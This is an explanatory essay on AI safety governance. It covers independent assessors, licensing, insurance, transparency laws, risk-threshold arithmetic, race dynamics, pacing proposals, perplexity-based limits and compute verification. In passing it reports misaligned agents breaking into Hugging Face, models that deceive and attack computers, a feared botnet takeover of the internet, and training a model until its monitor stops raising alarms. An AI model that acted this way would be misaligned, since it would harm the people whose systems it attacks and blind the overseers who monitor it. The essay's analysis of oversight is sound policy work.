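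A US House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the Boeing delegates who answered a 2016 internal survey had perceived potential "undue pressure" in their work. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements.

The FAA had used delegates for many years on aircraft that proved very safe, so delegation can work. On the MAX, however, people who might have objected lacked a crucial fact, and some of those closest to the design worked under pressure from the company they were checking. Congress responded in late 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and giving the FAA a say over who serves as a delegate.

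AI assessors are more independent than Boeing's delegates because they do not work for the developer. But the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, and it eventually grounded the MAX. An embedded assessor who thinks a model is too dangerous to train can only tell the developer and, if the contract allows, the public.

### Four possible remedies

Governments could license private verifiers. A developer would still choose its verifier, but a verifier that did careless work could lose its licence. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a similar scheme in which the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI systems. A developer with a certificate would gain some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. This protection gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. The scheme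 would therefore depend on the state noticing bad verifiers, which is difficult if serious failures are rare. An authority that assigned verifiers and paid them from a common fund would remove the developer's choice and most of the verifier's temptation to be lenient.

Insurers have a more direct reason to be careful, because they lose money if they are wrong. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that would not open its records, and could charge more to one with poor monitoring. This could work well for common, moderate harms, such as an agent deleting customers' files, but it works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion in capital, and a model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the insurer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $10 million a year, and it would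 have a hundredth of society's incentive to prevent the disaster.

Public auditors do not need an invitation, and the law can let them demand documents, interview staff in private and stop a project. However, they may lack enough specialists, and a government that wants its own AI companies to win may not want its auditors to be strict. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei has proposed that qualified third parties test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that a government agency be able to block or withdraw a model that poses unacceptable risks. He bases this proposal on the FAA. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, anyone who copies the FAA should also ask how the agency would learn that a developer had changed a system after the tests.

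A shared standards body would define what an embedded assessor should get, which OpenAI points out nobody has done. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that readers be told about redactions and limits on access. Apollo Research has published principles that centre on publicly reported assessments of specific claims. With an agreed minimum, the public could see at once when a company had offered less. But a standards body would not itself examine companies, and if developers dominated it, they might set a minimum that they already meet.

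These remedies address different weaknesses, so governments could combine them. A standards body could define adequate access, licensed verifiers could do most of the checking, insurers could price the ordinary risks, and public auditors could handle the tests where a mistake would be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* moves partway towards this. It would require every frontier developer to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and access. The assured funding would probably help independence most, provided that it does not come from the company being evaluated. Reliable access matters about as much, since METR depends on developers for access.

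### What the law requires

American law has so far focused on transparency. Anthropic said in its policy proposal that regular risk reports and independent evaluators would go beyond what California and New York already required. The Decoder describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported before Amodei concluded that transparency was no longer enough.

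California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, and would give the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Such a register makes it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but it does not give auditors any right of access to developers. Certification under the original version of SB 813 was voluntary, so a developer could avoid the scrutiny by giving up the legal protection that came with it.

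The European Union's AI Act imposes firmer duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act lets developers do this testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, adds a commitment to use independent external evaluators. The code makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can request access to the model, including its source code. The American assessors described here have no comparable legal power, since they all work by agreement with the company.

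UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and says they agreed to independent evaluations. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. The accord is also voluntary, so a company would not break any law by choosing a friendly assessor or giving a good one too little to look at.

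## What waiting costs when rivals do not wait

Suppose the assessors get all the access they want, and everyone at the designer's company accepts their finding that the new model has a 2% chance of a serious failure. People at the company may still disagree about whether to run it. To decide, they also need to know what they would gain from the model, how much harm a failure would do, and what their competitors will do if they wait.

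### A limit on the chance of failure

Let B be the gain if the system is safe, L the loss if it fails, and p the chance that it fails. If not running it counts as zero, then running it is worth, on average,

(1 − p)B − pL

This is above zero only if B is greater than p(B + L), so the company should run the system only if

p < B/(B + L)

Suppose an assistant that answers questions about bills would earn the company $2 million, and a fault would cost it $8 million in refunds and lost customers. The highest acceptable chance of failure is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, so a 2% chance is acceptable. Suppose instead that a much more capable model would earn $10 billion, and a failure would do $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. The limit falls to about 0.01%, so a 2% chance is 200 times too high.

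The answer also depends heavily on the gain, B. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Someone who values the gain at $10 trillion gets a limit of about 9%, with the same $100 trillion loss. But B should include only what people would lose if the company did not run this system now. If a safer system could deliver the same cures two years later, B is the value of having them two years sooner.

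### When waiting buys evidence

The rule compares running a system with never running it, but the designer can often wait and find out more. Suppose a system would earn $100 million if it is safe and lose $900 million if it fails, so the rule allows at most a 10% chance of failure. If the designer puts that chance at 8%, running the system now is worth $20 million on average, and the rule permits it.

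She could instead have auditors test the system for six months, which would reduce the gain to $90 million. The auditors catch 75% of faulty systems and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and the company abandons any system they flag. The chance that the system is sound and passes is 87.4%, which adds about $79 million to the average. The chance that it is faulty and passes is 2%, which subtracts $18 million. Waiting is therefore worth about $61 million, three times as much as running the system now. Waiting would still be better even if the delay halved the gain.

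Waiting is the better choice only because the auditors can tell faulty systems from sound ones. If they flagged 5% of each, waiting would be worth about $10 million, and the company would do better to run the system immediately.

Amodei makes a similar point about pauses. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. This seems right for faults that researchers can already observe, but it is less clear for hidden aims, because nobody knows whether two years would be enough to find a reliable test for them.

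### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. In the example of the very capable model, the company gets the $10 billion and the whole world bears most of the damage. If the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so the limit based only on its own gains and losses is 10/510, or about 2%. That is nearly 200 times the limit that counts everyone's losses. An executive who honestly applied the rule to the company's accounts could therefore take a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

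It also leaves out consent. A surgeon may offer a patient an operation with a 2% chance of death because the patient can refuse, but she may not perform it on a passer-by who hasn't agreed to it, even if passers-by would benefit on average. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and most people have never agreed to the risks that AI developers take.

Averages make the most sense for decisions that people can repeat. A company that loses $8 million on one assistant can earn it back on the next few, but nobody recovers from human extinction. Even a small risk adds up if developers keep taking it. If they run one new system a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 63%.

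Waiting can do irreversible harm too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who would die during a delay have not consented to it either. Extinction is different, though, because humanity survives a delay and can still build the system afterwards. The harms of waiting are easier to compare with those of smaller disasters.

Finally, applying the rule requires a value for p. If the limit is 0.01% and the designer can only say that the chance of failure is between 0.001% and 1%, she cannot use the rule to decide, and the dispute over who has to prove what remains.

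### If a rival will run a similar system anyway

Executives often say that holding a model back achieves nothing if a rival will run a similar one. Suppose the rival's system has a chance q of causing a catastrophe that ruins everyone, including the designer's company. If the two systems fail independently and the rival's plans are fixed, the difference between running her system and not running it is

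(1 − q) × [(1 − p)B − pL]

The part in square brackets has not changed, so neither has the limit on p. The rival's recklessness makes the world more dangerous, but it does not increase the amount of danger the designer may add.

The answer changes if her decision affects what the rival does. Suppose only one company can win the market, so the rival will not run its system if she runs hers. Her limit becomes (B + qL)/(B + L). With a gain (B) of $10 billion, a loss (L) of $100 trillion and a 5% chance (q) that the rival's system causes a catastrophe, her limit rises from 0.01% to about 5%. Competition can justify taking about 500 times as much risk, but only if running her system keeps the rival's out of use.

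A company usually has less influence than this. If its presence lowers the rival's risk from 5% to 4.9%, the company can accept a risk of only about 0.1% from its own system. If its presence makes the rival hurry and raises the rival's risk to 5.1%, even a perfectly safe system would not be worth running.

### The argument every developer can make

Anthropic was founded on the claim that it can lower other developers' risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a developer shows that careful practices are possible and its competitors copy them. When a recruit joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in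 the lead speeds up the whole field.

The argument against waiting is stronger when a rival might deliberately misuse AI. In a paper about the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. It thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. A company that stops working on frontier models may also lose its ability to study the most dangerous faults. The public may then lose systems that could help defend against other people's AI.

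These are serious reasons, but every developer can give them. Suppose five companies each run a system with a 5% chance of catastrophe because each expects the others to go ahead. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. All five may sincerely believe they are the most careful, but at least four of them must be wrong. Governments make the same argument about each other. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejects a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calls Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China.

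The argument could still be right in some cases, since one developer may be safer than the others and may influence them. But outsiders cannot identify that developer from the argument alone. They need evidence, such as safety practices that competitors adopted because of that developer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic draws others into its race to the top but says it also draws them into a race to superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

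### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Competition has already changed at least one company's promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable, and from 2023 it committed the company to pause if its models outgrew them. A revision effective 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

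Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

Anthropic may well be right that a pause by one company would do little to reduce everyone else's risk. But the old pledge also bound the company before it had a particular model it wanted to sell. The new condition is much easier to escape, because nobody has a significant lead in a close race, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

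Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks anyone can build it safely, or how he would find out if nobody could.

### Proposals to slow down together

If developers run risky systems because they expect their rivals to, an agreement could let them all wait. In his September essay, Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier" and gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that he thinks a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

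Amodei's first step is for AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He warns that some coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competitors that agree to hold back products can break competition law. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards now because laws take time. He also wants to keep restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China.

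On 30 November, he followed this with an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises its five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before they train advanced models or deploy them internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
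- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period would matter more as development became faster. Suppose AI helps a developer produce four successive models in 120, 60, 30 and 15 days. A 90-day wait before each one would add 75% to the time for the first but make the last take seven times as long. The developer could produce at most about four generations a year, however quickly the systems worked. But the law would need a good definition of a new model, or a developer could avoid the wait by calling each one an update.

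Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. This would make them bear more of the loss, at least for harms small enough for them to pay for.

According to Amodei, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) also reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's own policy no longer clearly required this step, and InfoCom says the company described the decision as independent of any security incidents. Six weeks is short, but the delay is evidence that a leading company can wait a little without an agreement. OpenAI's training pauses and its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra also suggest this.

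Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show how much of his objection is about rivals and how much is about the benefits of AI. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and tests but doubts they would restrain a company that wanted to comply only on paper.

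### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and Brockman accept that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They still want the industry to adopt their limits on superintelligence, with thresholds that developers may cross only after showing adequate safeguards.

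The "High" and "Critical" thresholds in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These thresholds work only for abilities that somebody has thought to test. A threshold based on general capability would apply even if nobody knew what the next model could do.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes the case for basing it on perplexity. A model that predicts text assigns a probability to each possible next token. Take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, reverse the sign, and average over a long text. The result is the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The middle column converts them into a typical probability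 for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Large changes in ability accompanied these seemingly modest improvements in prediction, and Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This unpredictability is a good reason to have a general limit, but it also means nobody can say with much confidence whether developers should stop at 0.75 or 0.69.

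Pachocki proposes that developers stay within a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He has not said where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI also has not specified governments' role. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea and says the details will matter a lot.

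One of those details is how to compare companies. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800 longer ones. If the logarithms total 800 for both, the first model scores 0.8 per token and the second scores 1.0. Developers could correct for this by scoring per character, but they would also have to use the same text, since computer code is easier to predict than poetry. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure applies to the model before post-training, so it misses any later gains from reinforcement learning.

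### How rivals could check each other

An agreement to wait is of little use if each side suspects the other of secretly continuing. OpenAI says it paused its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An organisation with teams in two rival companies could assure each that the other was keeping to the agreement, without revealing trade secrets. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its assignment at OpenAI is too narrow for it to give that assurance.

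To check a limit on perplexity, evaluators could run each company's model on unpublished text and calculate the score themselves. This would catch false scores but not hidden models. To look for those, evaluators would need to account for the company's computing power.

Suppose a company's data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 30 days, they can perform about 10^26 operations. A secret training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about a tenth of that. Inspectors who can account for 99% of the month's computing can rule out the whole run having happened there in that month, but inspectors who can account for only 85% cannot. The company could also spread the run over many months or use a data centre it had not declared, so inspectors would need reliable records of where the chips were.

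Governments that distrust each other would need stronger checks than companies in one country, such as the unannounced inspections and hardware checks in Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level. The Toda Peace Institute recommends drawing on decades of arms control experience, and wants a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both speeding up work on verification technology and extending America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. These two aims may conflict, because a government has less reason to accept inspectors if it thinks an agreement would lock in its rival's lead.

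The checks do not have to be perfect. If inspectors would discover a secret run within a month, before the cheat gained more than a month's advantage, the other side could restart its work without having lost much. But if AI development accelerates as Amodei expects, a month's advantage will become more valuable, and inspectors will have to work faster.

### Whether partial safety work only delays failure

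Even an agreement that everyone keeps might not help much if developers badly use the time it gives them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that some safety work could make the outcome worse. They assume that AI systems will fail sooner or later, that a more powerful system will do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before failing. If all three hold, safety work makes the failure more harmful, just as equipment that helps a climber get higher makes an inevitable fall worse.

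Suppose a system without safety work fails early and does one unit of harm. With safety work, it either never fails or fails later, when it is powerful enough to do ten units. Safety work then reduces the expected harm only if it has more than a 90% chance of preventing failure altogether. With an 80% chance, the expected harm is two units, twice as much as without safety work.

One reply is that failure is not inevitable, so safety work might succeed completely. Another is that safety work can limit the damage when a system fails, for example through better containment or faster shutdown. In the example, if safety work cut the harm of a late failure from ten units to two, it would need only a 50% chance of preventing the failure. Cappelen and his co-authors consider both kinds of reply and think both run into difficulties intrinsic to AI safety.

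Their argument also works only if early failures stop or redirect development. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring and helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, so a limited failure can be useful. But OpenAI resumed training within weeks. If developers keep building more powerful systems after each small disaster, leaving weak systems unsafe allows those disasters without preventing the large one.

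The argument is more worrying for safety work that removes the visible signs of a fault, such as training a model until a monitor stops raising alarms. It applies less to work that measures faults without hiding them, because the results can give developers a reason to stop. It also applies directly to OpenAI's thresholds, because a developer whose safeguard only appeared adequate could go on to build a system that would do more harm when it failed.
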